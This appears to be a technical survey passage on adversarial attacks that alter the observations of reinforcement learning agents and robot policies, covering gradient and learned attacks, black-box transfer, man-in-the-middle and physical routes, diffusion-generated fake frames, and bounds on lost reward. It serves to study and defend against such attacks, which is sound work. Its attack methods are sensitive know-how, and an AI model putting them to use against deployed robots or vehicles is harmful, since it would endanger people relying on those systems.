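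For larger tasks, the same work uses PPO to train a second network as the adversary. This network receives the true state and outputs a change to each sensor value, which the program reduces where needed to fit the budget. On a simulated four-legged robot, Robust Sarsa reduced the return from 5,687 to 268, mostly by stopping the robot from moving. The learned adversary made it walk backwards, which lowered the return to −872. The work puts "optimal" in quotation marks when describing such adversaries because a trained network only approximates the worst case.

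Learning an adversary is much harder when the observations are images. An Atari observation contains more than 6,000 numbers, and the adversary would have to learn how to change each of them. Qiaoben and colleagues instead first train a separate policy to earn the lowest possible return, with no victim involved. Then, at each step of the attack, they use an ordinary targeted image attack, which follows gradients to find a small change to the picture that makes the victim's action probabilities resemble those of the bad policy.

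The two-stage method reduced the Space Invaders agent's score to 0. It also did more damage than the learned adversary on three of four simulated robots. On the fourth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, the learned adversary reduced the score to −658, compared with −315 for the two-stage method. The two-stage method needs a large enough budget to make the victim copy the bad policy closely, because a victim that copies only some of the actions may never reach the bad outcome.

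In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin altered the frames that a DQN agent received in Space Invaders to make it take the actions of Rainbow, a better agent. With changes equivalent to about 1.5 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, the DQN agent scored almost as well as Rainbow, which suggests that small changes can make one agent closely copy another. A single gradient step was enough to stop the agent taking its preferred action, but making it take a particular action required several.

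### Attacks with less access

The adversary can read the network's structure and weights in a white-box attack, but not in a black-box attack. This access lets it calculate gradients. The methods also differ in how much preparation they need.

| Method | Access to the target's network | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | Full | None |
| Critic attack | Full, including the critic | None |
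| Robust Sarsa | Full, but no critic needed | Record the agent's states, actions and rewards, then train a critic |
| Maximal action difference | Full | None |
| Learned adversary | None, but must be able to run the agent | Many episodes against the agent, with rewards |
| Two-stage attack | Full | Train a bad policy in the same environment |

An adversary without access to the target network can train a substitute on the same task, compute the attack on the substitute and use it on the target. Huang and colleagues tested this by training several networks for each Atari game. In one set of tests, the substitute had the same design and training algorithm as the target but different random starting weights. In another, the training algorithm also differed. The attacks became weaker as the adversary knew less, but even those computed on a substitute trained with a different algorithm substantially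 reduced the target's score in most games.

Attacks under the ℓ1 norm transferred best. For most games and algorithms, they did nearly as much damage when computed on a substitute as on the target itself. This may be because any network trained on Pong responds to something that looks like a ball, whereas faint noise exploits details that differ between networks. All these substitutes were trained in the target's own environment, which is easy for an Atari game but may be impossible for a company's private robot simulator.

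Time is another practical obstacle, because most of these attacks require a new calculation for every observation, fast enough to keep up with the agent. Hussenot and colleagues avoided this by computing a single pattern in advance. They recorded one episode without interfering, calculated the gradient for each frame, summed the gradients and scaled the result to the budget. They then added the same pattern to every frame of five new episodes.

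Under the ℓ2 norm, a constant pattern with a budget equivalent to one brightness level per pixel reduced Rainbow to the score of an agent acting at random. Reducing DQN to that score took about two levels. Constant patterns had little effect under the ℓ∞ norm, possibly because the ℓ2 norm allows a stronger pattern in the places that matter most. With 7,056 pixels, a budget of one level each has a Euclidean length of 84 levels, which is also enough to change 100 pixels by 8.4 levels. The pattern needs no calculation during the game, but computing it beforehand required white-box access.

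### Who could alter a robot's observations

An adversary could alter the numbers inside the robot's computer, the signal between the sensor and the computer, or the scene that the sensor records.

The first route requires the most access, although many experiments implicitly assume it. An Atari agent usually bases each action on the last four frames. Hussenot and colleagues point out that an attack on all four has to change frames already in the agent's memory, and may exceed the budget by changing the same frame several times. They therefore altered only the newest frame. Someone who can rewrite the agent's memory might also be able to replace its policy, which *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists as a separate target of attack.

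Some adversarial changes are too small for an ordinary image format to store. Huang and colleagues often reduced scores by half or more with a budget of 0.001, on a scale where one brightness level is about 0.004. Rounding the altered picture to whole brightness levels removes the change, so the adversary would have to insert it after the rounding, just before the picture enters the network. The result shows how sensitive the networks are, but nobody could produce this attack by changing the scene in front of an ordinary 8-bit camera.

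The second route is a man-in-the-middle attack, one of the threats Zhang and colleagues name. An adversary who controls the link between sensor and computer can change each reading before the agent receives it. Most of the methods above also require the adversary to know the correct reading and calculate the change without a noticeable delay.

An adversary can change the scene without access to the robot's electronics, but has less control over the resulting pixels, which vary with distance, angle and light. Researchers have caused errors in image classifiers with physical changes such as stickers on road signs. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might mislead a self-driving car's lane-following policy, but they did not test this. Huang, Zhang, Qiaoben, Hussenot and their colleagues ran their attacks only in games or simulators. An attack on a robot must also do more than cause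 one classification error, because the robot receives many pictures of the object as it moves and may recover from one wrong action.

### Changing what an image shows

Attacks with a small ℓ∞ budget leave the content of a picture largely intact. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes tests with such attacks too easy. In their driving-simulator example, noise of up to 15 brightness levels makes the picture visibly grainy, but the pedestrians stay where they are, so a defence that removes the noise can recover the true scene. An agent that passes this test may still fail when an attack replaces the picture with a clean one of a different scene.

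An ℓ∞ budget excludes such pictures even when they differ from the true one in only a few pixels. Suppose a ball in an 84 × 84 picture covers 4 pixels and is 0.6 brighter than its background. Moving it elsewhere changes 8 pixels by 0.6, which has a Euclidean length of 1.7, while noise of 15/255 in every pixel has a length of 4.9. Moving the ball is the smaller change by Euclidean length, but the change of 0.6 in each of those pixels is about ten times an ℓ∞ budget of 15/255.

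Sun and colleagues' attack, SHIFT, generates images with a diffusion model, a network that starts with random noise and removes it in steps until an image emerges. They first train the model on normal play to generate the next frame from the previous frames and actions. During an attack, they adjust each step in the direction that lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)), the same quantity as in the critic attack. A further adjustment keeps the image realistic by using an autoencoder, a network that has learned to compress and reconstruct normal frames but reconstructs unusual ones poorly.

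One version, SHIFT-O, bases each image on the true history and changes part of the scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, bases each image on its own earlier images, so the agent sees a consistent sequence of events that are not happening. In the driving example, the images show the car already past the crossing.

Sun and colleagues tested both versions on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, against an agent with a diffusion-based defence. An undefended agent scores 34 without interference. The defended agent still scored between 28 and 31 under attacks with ℓ∞ budgets of 1 or 15 brightness levels, which changed its action in 3% to 10% of steps. SHIFT-O reduced its score to 22 and SHIFT-I to 11. Rotating the picture by one degree changed slightly more actions than SHIFT-O did, 27% compared with 23%, but the agent still scored 27, which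 again shows that the damage depends on which actions change and not only on how many.

SHIFT requires more access than most attacks. Its adversary knows the policy and any defences, receives the true state at every step and has a clean copy of the environment. Each new environment needs its own diffusion model, although one model works against different policies in the same environment. The tests covered only games and a driving simulator. The evidence that the pictures look realistic is weaker than it seems, because one of the main measures is the autoencoder error that the attack reduces.

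An agent can fail under SHIFT even if its policy is good. If a picture shows an empty crossing and no earlier frame contradicts it, driving on may be the best action given the available information.

Earlier frames often contradict the altered one. When SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago, an agent with a memory could notice the sudden disappearance. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but its frames drift away from the true scene, and a single correct frame can expose the attack. Sun and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between changing the meaning of a picture, matching the frames the agent has already received and staying close to the true scene. They found no existing attack that does all three well.

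## How a wrong observation becomes a wrong action and lost reward

A policy responds the same way to a wrong reading whether a faulty sensor or an adversary produced it. The amount of lost reward depends on where the agent is at the time. In the earlier example, the car loses 106 in reward if a 4-metre GPS error makes it turn into the wall, but only 4 if the error makes it miss the turn. When the car is 50 metres short of the wall's end, it drives on with or without the error and loses no reward.

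### From reading to action

Agents such as a DQN choose the action with the highest estimated value, or score, written Q̂(o,a) for observation o. An error then leads to a loss in four steps:

1. The agent receives o instead of the true state s.
2. The network calculates the scores Q̂(o,a) instead of Q̂(s,a).
3. If a different action now has the highest score, the agent takes that action.
4. The agent loses the difference in true value between the two actions in state s, and carries on from whichever state the new action leads to.

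Whether the action changes depends on the estimated gap between the highest and second-highest action scores. The lost reward depends on the true action gap in state s. The two gaps can differ a lot if the network's estimates are poor. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, a 2015 paper on learning from noisy value estimates, adds that errors can spread from one state to another during training, until an action whose true value is far below the best action's looks like the best one.

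*ReplayLens* (2026) gives a condition under which an observation error cannot change the action. Suppose that no score changes by more than L for each unit of change in the observation. An error of size d can then lower the top score by at most Ld and raise another by at most Ld, so the top action stays the same if the estimated gap is larger than 2Ld. In the earlier Atari calculation, the gap between "up" and "down" was 0.2 and the attack reduced it by 0.28, so the top action changed from "up" to "down". Doubling every score would not have prevented this, because it would have doubled both the gap and the effect of the attack.

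If an agent always picks the highest-scoring action, an error too small to change which action that is does no harm at that step. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows a moment in Pong when an attack visibly changed the agent's scores but not its action. An agent that samples its actions from the policy's probabilities has no such threshold, because any shift in those probabilities makes some actions a little more likely and others less likely.

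A second inequality, from Kolomeytsev's *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026), limits the lost reward. If all of an agent's scores are within Λ of the true action values, the action it chooses is worth at most 2Λ less than the best one, because the best action's score can be too low by at most Λ and the chosen action's score too high by at most Λ. Kolomeytsev applies this to errors that arise while a network is learning, but the argument holds for any source of error, including a wrong reading.

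A mistake that loses a lot of reward therefore requires a large error in at least one score. For the car to lose 106 by turning early, a score must be wrong by at least 53. The score for turning is actually wrong by 110, because turning is worth −100 at the car's true position and 10 at the reported one.

### Why most wrong actions cost little

If the error in the scores is random and about equally large everywhere, the agent rarely makes mistakes that lose much reward. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that an agent is more likely to confuse two actions when their values are close, but then it loses little by choosing the wrong one. *Taming the Noise* concludes that the damage is greatest when the gap between the two values is about as large as the noise.

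A small calculation shows the pattern. Suppose there are two actions, and noise changes the difference between their scores by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 1:

| True gap | Probability of the wrong action | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.004 |

The average lost reward peaks at a gap of about 0.75. With a gap of 0.1, the agent chooses wrongly almost half the time but loses less than a third as much reward on average.

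An agent can even choose wrongly at every opportunity and lose almost no reward. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which an agent can repeatedly eat cake for a reward of 1, but each time has a 50% chance of ending up in a permanently bad state. The rewards are set so that not eating is better by a tiny amount ε. An error of ε in the estimated values is enough to make the agent eat every time, the worst available policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, that policy's value is only about 2ε below the best.

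Kolomeytsev extends the inequality from a single decision to an average over many states. Suppose that action gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and every score is within 0.5 of the true value. Only the 10% of states with a gap of 1 or less are at risk, and a mistake there loses at most 1, so the average loss is at most 0.1 per decision. Doubling the possible error to 1 quadruples this limit to 0.4, because 20% of states are then at risk and a mistake can lose 2. The average covers the states in the agent's training data, so we can infer little from it about an agent that errors have led into unusual states.

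Games have many moments when the choice of action hardly matters. In Pong, an agent that moves its paddle the wrong way while the ball is far off has time to correct the mistake. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) therefore proposes attacking only at selected moments, such as when the ball is close to the paddle. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that attacking one or two well-chosen steps was enough to succeed in Atari games, and a single step was enough in the driving simulator TORCS.

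Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, directly measured how much reward an agent loses when it makes mistakes. They stopped a game at some point, replaced the agent's next n actions with random ones, and then let the agent continue normally. They repeated this many times from the same point and averaged the lost reward.

One of the agents that Grushin and colleagues studied played Beamrider, a shooting game. A single random action had very little effect in most situations, but 16 in a row usually hurt the agent's performance. They then estimated a safety margin for each moment, which is the number of random actions the agent could take before its expected loss passed a chosen limit. The 5% of moments with the lowest safety margins contained 47% of the agent's losses.

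These experiments replaced the agent's actions but did not change its observations, so they measure only the last step, from wrong action to lost reward. A random action may also be the one the agent would have chosen. An adversary who picks the worst action would reduce the reward more in the same number of steps.

Grushin and colleagues used the spread between the agent's highest and lowest scores as a quick estimate of the margins. This estimate was unreliable for one Pong agent, whose network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations. An engineer who uses an agent's own scores to find dangerous moments may therefore miss some.

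### Robots with continuous actions

A robot chooses a steering angle or a motor torque from a continuous range, so it has no distinct second-best action. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) notes that the action gap typically vanishes in such tasks, because an action extremely close to the best one has almost the same value. The loss from a wrong action depends on how fast the value falls as the action moves away from the best one. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, steering 1 degree off loses a hundredth as much value as steering 10 degrees off. If a car is driving along the edge of a drop, the value may fall much faster when it steers toward the drop than when it steers away.

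The size of the change in an agent's action can be a poor guide to how much reward the agent loses. Wang and colleagues attacked a simulated two-legged walker that used camera images, changing each pixel by at most 24 brightness levels. They measured the change in the action probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. Their attack, CIVA, changes the image to lower the agent's estimate of its future return. They also tried a version that lowered only the reward the agent predicted for the next step.

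| Attack | Change in action probabilities (KL) | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal action difference | 0.753 | 1.8% |
| DAPGD | 0.775 | 18.8% |
| Constant pattern | 1.000 | 23.3% |
| Illusory attack | 1.018 | 16.5% |
| CIVA, next-step reward only | 1.054 | 4.8% |
| CIVA | 1.130 | 26.1% |
| PA-AD | 1.350 | 17.4% |

The first two attacks changed the actions by almost the same amount, but one reduced the reward ten times as much as the other. PA-AD changed the actions most, yet it reduced the reward less than CIVA did. Wang and colleagues attribute the next-step version's weakness to its target, the predicted reward for one step, which has little to do with the return over a whole episode. Each figure is an average of only five episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The size of the change predicted the loss better in Pong, where the two attacks that changed the action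 probabilities most also made the agent lose the most points.

### Adding up the losses

An agent makes many decisions, so the cost of one mistake is only part of the total. The value of an action already includes everything that follows from it, provided the agent's later readings are correct. Later mistakes add their own costs. The total loss is therefore the sum of the action gaps for all the mistakes the agent makes, with later ones discounted:

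loss = average of [g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …]

Here gₜ is the true gap between the right action and the one the agent takes at step t, or zero if it takes the right one. The average is over the states the agent visits when it acts on faulty readings, and these may differ from the states it would visit with accurate readings.

Zhang and colleagues describe a task small enough to calculate this exactly. It has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. Action A1 keeps the agent where it is. Action A2 moves it to the next state, from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 for choosing A2 in S1, or A1 in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. (The printed list of transitions contradicts this in places, but the values that Zhang and colleagues derive agree with it.)

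With correct readings, the best policy is to take the rewarded action in every state. With a discount factor of 0.99, this policy earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 from any starting state. A wrong action earns nothing in that step, but the agent can earn 1 per step again from the next state. The action gap is therefore 1 in all three states, and an agent that chooses wrongly with probability p at every step loses 100p in total.

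Suppose that the agent keeps this policy but its sensor becomes unreliable. The results are as follows:

| Readings | Return from S1 | Return from S2 | Return from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% wrong, at random | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 10% chosen by an adversary | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Entirely random | 55.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| All chosen by an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

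In the second row, the sensor gives a wrong reading in 10% of steps, with each of the two other states equally likely. In S1, both wrong readings lead to the wrong action. The agent takes A1 in both S2 and S3, so mistaking one for the other makes no difference, but a reading of S1 in either state makes it leave. The agent therefore chooses the wrong action 10% of the time in S1 and only 5% of the time in S2 and S3.

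The agent leaves S1 as soon as it gets a correct reading, so in the long run it spends only about 2.7% of steps there. Its overall error rate is therefore 0.027 × 10% + 0.973 × 5% ≈ 5.1%, which corresponds to a loss of about 5.1.

The adversary in the third row also controls 10% of the readings, at randomly chosen steps, but always chooses a reading that leads to the wrong action. It reports S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3. The error rate is 10% in every state, and the loss is exactly 10. Choosing which steps to attack would help this adversary very little, because every mistake loses the same reward apart from discounting.

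The entirely random sensor reports each state a third of the time, regardless of where the agent is. The agent therefore takes A1 in two thirds of steps, which is wrong in S1 and right in S2 and S3. It leaves every state with the same probability, so in the long run it spends a third of its time in each. Its error rate is (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 4/9, which gives a return of about 55.6. The exact return varies slightly with the starting state. If an adversary chooses every reading, the agent takes the wrong action at every step and gets no reward.

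### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In the three-state task, a mistake does not affect the rewards the agent can receive afterwards. Suppose instead that a walking robot receives a reward of 1 per step while upright. A wrong action makes it fall permanently, and it receives −1 per step from that step on. With the same discount factor, the return is 100 for staying upright and −100 for falling, so the action gap is 200.

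If wrong readings lead to the wrong action with probability 0.001 per step, an agent in the three-state task loses 0.1 of reward and the robot loses 18.2. The robot's loss is a little under 200 times as large because it can fall only once.

Although the robot takes the wrong action in only one in a thousand steps while upright, it also spends 9% of its discounted time on the ground, a state it would otherwise never have visited. *FERPO* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, shows how such differences build up. At each step, the change in action probabilities adds a little to the difference between the states visited with and without the errors. The environment's transitions carry earlier differences forward but cannot enlarge them. If the action probabilities change by at most δ, the shift is therefore at most γδ/(1 − γ) of the agent's discounted time, or 9.9% for the robot.

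### A bound on the total loss

Zhang and colleagues proved a general limit on what an adversary can take from a policy. It uses the total variation distance, D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If wrong readings change the probabilities of two actions from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same, and 1 if the agent switches entirely to other actions. Their Theorem 5 states that, in every state,

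value lost ≤ α × (largest D_TV between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ)),

where the largest distance is over all states s and all permitted observations ŝ in B(s). The constant is

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward).

The bound requires no knowledge of the action gaps or of how the environment works. It also covers natural error, because the proof compares the original policy with any other policy, including the effective policy that results from a noisy sensor.

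For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the constant is 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.0001) = 19,802. In the three-state task, an adversary who controls every reading changes the policy's action completely, so the distance is 1 and the bound on the loss is 19,802. The actual loss is 100, which is everything the agent could have earned. If the adversary controls 10% of the readings, the bound is 1,980 and the loss is 10. The bound is informative for this task only if it is below 100, which requires the action probabilities to change by less than about half a percentage point.

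At the other extreme, an agent that ignores its readings and tosses a coin earns 50 in the three-state task, and no adversary can reduce that. The distance and the loss are both zero, so the bound is exact.

The bound is loose here because it must cover the worst possible task. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible action gap is 2/(1 − γ) = 200. If every mistake reduced the return by that much and the agent made one with probability δ at each step, the losses would add up to at most 200δ/(1 − γ) = 20,000δ. The three-state task has a gap of only 1, so the bound is about 200 times too high for it.

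For the walking robot with δ = 0.001, the bound allows a loss of 19.8, which is close to the robot's actual loss of 18.2. A general bound that uses only the discount factor and the largest reward therefore cannot be much lower. An engineer who knows the action gaps can get a tighter bound by replacing 200 with the largest gap in the task.

The published constant is about 1% too small. The proof relies on an earlier result about changes in policy but leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one of its two terms. Restoring it gives α = 2/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 in this example. With a one-in-a-million chance of the wrong action at each step, the robot loses 0.0200, which exceeds the published bound of 0.0198. The correction makes no practical difference, and the theorem still serves its main use, which is to justify training penalties that keep a policy's action probabilities similar across nearby observations.

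### Irregular networks and fragile policies

A small error in a reading can cause a large error in a score for two reasons. The total error can be split into two parts:

Q̂(o,a) − Q(s,a) = [Q̂(o,a) − Q(o,a)] + [Q(o,a) − Q(s,a)]

The first bracket is the network's error about the state the agent appears to be in. The second is the true difference in value between that state and the actual one, which would remain even if the network were perfect. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* similarly distinguishes vulnerable networks from policies with an intrinsic weakness.

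To play the Atari game Pong well, the network has to work out the ball's position and velocity from the picture. Faint adversarial noise doesn't move the ball, so the right action stays the same, and a network that recognised the ball correctly would still choose it. If the noise makes the agent move the wrong way, the network has misjudged the ball's position or velocity.

The car by the wall, by contrast, estimates the value of turning at the reported position exactly, but that value differs by 110 from the value at the true position. More accurate estimates would not prevent the crash.

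The grid task with traps, described earlier, shows that a policy can be fragile even without a neural network. The agent loses 1 each time it enters a trap, and the paper gives its return under attack as minus infinity, which is correct only without discounting. With the stated discount factor of 0.9, even an agent that entered a trap at every step would lose no more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A policy with memory can recover nearly all of this lost reward. In the same work, a standard POMDP solver found the best response to the adversary, which was kept fixed. The resulting policy uses just eight internal states to keep track of what has happened so far. The readings were as wrong as before, but their history gave the agent enough information to reach the target. The result may not hold against an adversary that adapts to the policy.

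Experiments on simulated robots suggest that the two weaknesses often occur together. The same work compared agents trained with a penalty that smooths the network's response, agents that had a memory and were trained against a learned adversary, and agents trained with both methods. On the four-legged robot, smoothing raised the return under the strongest of six types of attack from −872 to 2,511. Training with a memory and an adversary raised it to 716, and combining the methods raised it to 3,765. The combination also gave the best result on the other three robots, although on two of them the returns varied so much between episodes that the ranking is uncertain.

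Smoothing has a limit when the task requires different actions in similar states. On the one-legged hopper, agents trained with smoothing never matched those trained against an adversary, however strong the smoothing. At the strongest setting, the return without any attack was only 1,436, compared with 3,167 for an ordinary agent. The car is a simpler example of the same conflict, because two positions 4 metres apart on either side of the wall's end require different actions. A policy that takes the same action in both will either miss the turn or hit the wall.

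## Why aimed noise does more harm than random noise of the same size

An observation usually contains many numbers. Random changes to them push the agent's decision in different directions and mostly cancel out, while an adversary can choose changes that all push it the same way. With tens of thousands of inputs, aimed noise can affect the decision more than a hundred times as strongly as random noise of the same size. An adversary can also choose which wrong action the agent takes and when, so aimed noise can do far more harm even to an agent with only a few inputs.

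### How small changes add up

In the earlier Atari calculation, a network scored "up" 0.2 higher than "down" for a picture of 7,056 pixels, and each pixel affected this difference by 0.01 per unit of brightness. Now suppose every pixel becomes brighter or darker by ε. If all the changes favour "down", the difference falls by 7,056 × 0.01ε, or 70.56ε. If a coin toss determines the direction of each change, the total effect is zero on average, with a standard deviation of √7,056 × 0.01ε, or 0.84ε, because the variances of independent changes add. The aimed change therefore shifts the difference 84 times as much as a typical random one.

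For d inputs that each have a weight of w:

aimed effect = d × wε

typical random effect = √d × wε

The ratio between them is √d. For an agent that receives four frames, or 28,224 pixel values, it is 168.

The table shows how often the network in this example would choose "down" if "up" normally led by 0.2 in every frame. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the limits on pixel brightness.

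| Change to each pixel, in brightness levels | Wrong action, random directions | Wrong action, aimed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | practically 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 60 | 16% | 100% |
| 200 | 38% | 100% |

Aimed noise of about 0.7 brightness levels is enough to change the agent's action. Random noise has to reach about 60 levels to change the action in a sixth of frames, and it can never change it in more than half of them, because it is as likely to push the agent toward "up" as toward "down".

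Many experiments draw each random change uniformly from between −ε and ε. Most of these changes are smaller than ε, so the noise is weaker than coin-toss noise by a factor of √3, and the ratio for four frames rises to 291. Part of the gap in these experiments therefore arises because the random noise is smaller than the limit allows. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by including coin-toss noise of the full size among its random baselines.

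With a limit on the change to each pixel (an ℓ∞ budget), the ratio is at most √d, and it is lower when the inputs have unequal weights, as they usually do. If only 100 of the 7,056 pixels affect the decision, and those 100 affect it equally, the ratio is √100 = 10. With a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the adversary can put all of the change into the pixels that matter, so the ratio is √d whatever the weights are.

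An adversary can do more harm than random noise even if it pushes only slightly more than half of the inputs in the harmful direction. Suppose it pushes 51% of 28,224 equally weighted inputs in the harmful direction and 49% in the opposite direction. After the opposing pushes cancel, the effect is the same as pushing 564 inputs in the harmful direction, compared with 168 for typical random noise. At 60%, the effect is 34 times that of random noise. This helps to explain how an attack computed on a substitute network can still work on the target.

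Errors also add up over time. In the earlier odometry example, independent random errors of 0.1 m/s typically put the robot's calculated position off by 1 metre after 100 seconds. An adversary who shifted every speed reading by 0.1 m/s in the same direction would put it off by 10 metres, as would an unintended constant bias of the same size.

### The distance to the nearest error

A decision boundary is the set of observations at which two actions have the same score. The smallest change to an observation that alters the agent's action goes straight to the nearest boundary, while a random change mostly runs parallel to it. In d dimensions, typically only about 1/√d of a random change's length points towards the boundary, so the change has to be about √d times as long to reach it.

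In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this for image classifiers with flat boundaries, then extended the result to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. The factor of √d is approximate because some random directions reach the boundary sooner than others.

To measure curvature, they consider the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point without crossing it. Let R be the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary, and r the distance from the observation to the boundary. For purely random noise, their condition is

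R ≥ 5ζdr,

where ζ is a constant of at least 1 that depends on how certain the result should be.

The factor d arises because random noise must travel about √d × r to reach the boundary. Over that distance, a sphere of radius R curves away from a flat surface by about (√d × r)²/(2R). If R = 5dr, this is r/10, so the boundary is still nearly flat at that scale. For 28,224 inputs, R must be at least 141,120 times r, which is less extreme than it sounds because r is often tiny. Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates were accurate for several deep networks, which suggests that the boundaries of those networks are fairly flat near ordinary images.

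A strongly curved boundary can shrink the gap between random and aimed noise. If the boundary is a sphere with the observation at its centre, noise has to travel the same distance to reach it in every direction, so aiming makes no difference. Curvature the other way can widen the gap. If the network scores a wrong action highest only inside a small, distant ball, random noise will almost always miss the ball, but an adversary can aim for it.

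Fawzi and colleagues also studied partly random noise, where the adversary can combine m random patterns in any way but cannot make any other change. The shortest such change that reaches a flat boundary has a length of about √(d/m) × r, where d is the number of inputs and r is the length of the shortest change possible without this restriction. For an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs, an adversary restricted to 282 random patterns, or 1% of d, needs a change about 10 times as long as r, while purely random noise has to be about 168 times as long as r.

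Errors under random noise also reveal how close the nearest aimed error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every input of an image classifier. If the boundary is flat and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy images wrong, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

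distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% it gives −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. This distance is the same however many inputs there are, because only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, but the total length of the noise grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

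Ford and colleagues compared this formula's predictions with the behaviour of several neural networks and found them close for most images. In one example, random noise with a typical length of 31.4 made a network label a picture as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246. A gradient search found one at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

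Making random errors much rarer moves the nearest error an adversary could aim for only a little further away. In the first example, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million increases the distance from 0.23 to 0.48. A test on a hundred thousand randomly altered images would then probably show no failures, even though an adversary could cause one with a change less than a tenth as long as the noise.

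Changing the boundary's shape would not solve this problem for images that already contain noise. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that covers error regions of any shape. It implies that, at a given error rate, at least half of all noisy images lie within the distance given by the formula from an error. A clean image may be further away.

Both works concern classifiers, but the same geometry applies to an agent that chooses between a few actions, with a wrong action in place of a wrong label. The geometry gives only the distance to a wrong action, not the reward the agent loses by taking it.

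### Early comparisons on agents

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) was among the first papers to compare random and adversarial noise on a reinforcement learning agent. The agent played Pong from 42 × 42 pixel images. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect, but random noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced the score. Noise from the single-step FGSM attack lowered the score at levels of 0.001 to 0.005.

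With 1,764 inputs, the linear calculation gives a ratio of 42. Kos and Song tested too few noise levels to check this figure, though their results are of the same order. Their random noise also increased each pixel by a random amount between zero and the limit. This brightened the whole picture, which may have caused some of the damage at 0.05.

They then tested how much the timing of an attack matters. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 frames per episode, had little effect. They next altered a frame only when the agent's own estimate of its future return was above 1.4, which suggested that it was about to score. This attack changed about 120 frames per episode and was very effective. (The text gives the budget for these tests as 0.001, but the plots give 0.005.) Random noise in every frame also affects the crucial moments, but it is less likely to change the action at any of them.

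Kos and Song also tried computing a new pattern only every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between, which worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. A pattern can evidently stay harmful for several frames, so the agent does not get the correct readings it would need to recover.

Zhang and colleagues compared random and aimed noise on three simulated robots trained with PPO and without any protection. They limited both kinds of noise to the same maximum change in each sensor value. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes.

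| Robot | Inputs | Budget | No noise | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random noise reduced the return by 8% on Hopper and 3% on Walker2d. On Humanoid, the return was 7% higher with random noise, though returns without noise varied a lot between episodes. The strongest attack reduced the return by 77% to 83% on all three.

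The number of inputs cannot fully explain these differences. Walker2d has 17 inputs, so √d is only about 4, yet the strongest attack, Robust Sarsa, reduced the robot's reward by 27 times as much as random noise did. The maximal action difference attack left Walker2d with a return of 4,469, almost the same as under random noise, so the harm on this robot depended mainly on which actions the attack caused. On Humanoid, the same attack reduced the return to 1,140.

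### Robot policies that take images and language

Researchers have since made similar comparisons on vision-language-action models, or VLAs. These networks take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the carrot", and output movements for a robot arm. Many learn by copying demonstrations instead of trial and error, but a wrong image can mislead them in the same way.

*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, on 40 simulated tasks. Its adversary knows the part of the network that processes images but not the part that chooses actions. The adversary changes the image to make the network's internal description of the scene as different as possible from the correct one. The table shows how often the robot failed.

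| Largest change per pixel value | Uniform random noise | Aimed noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| 2 brightness levels | 24.3% | 39.2% |
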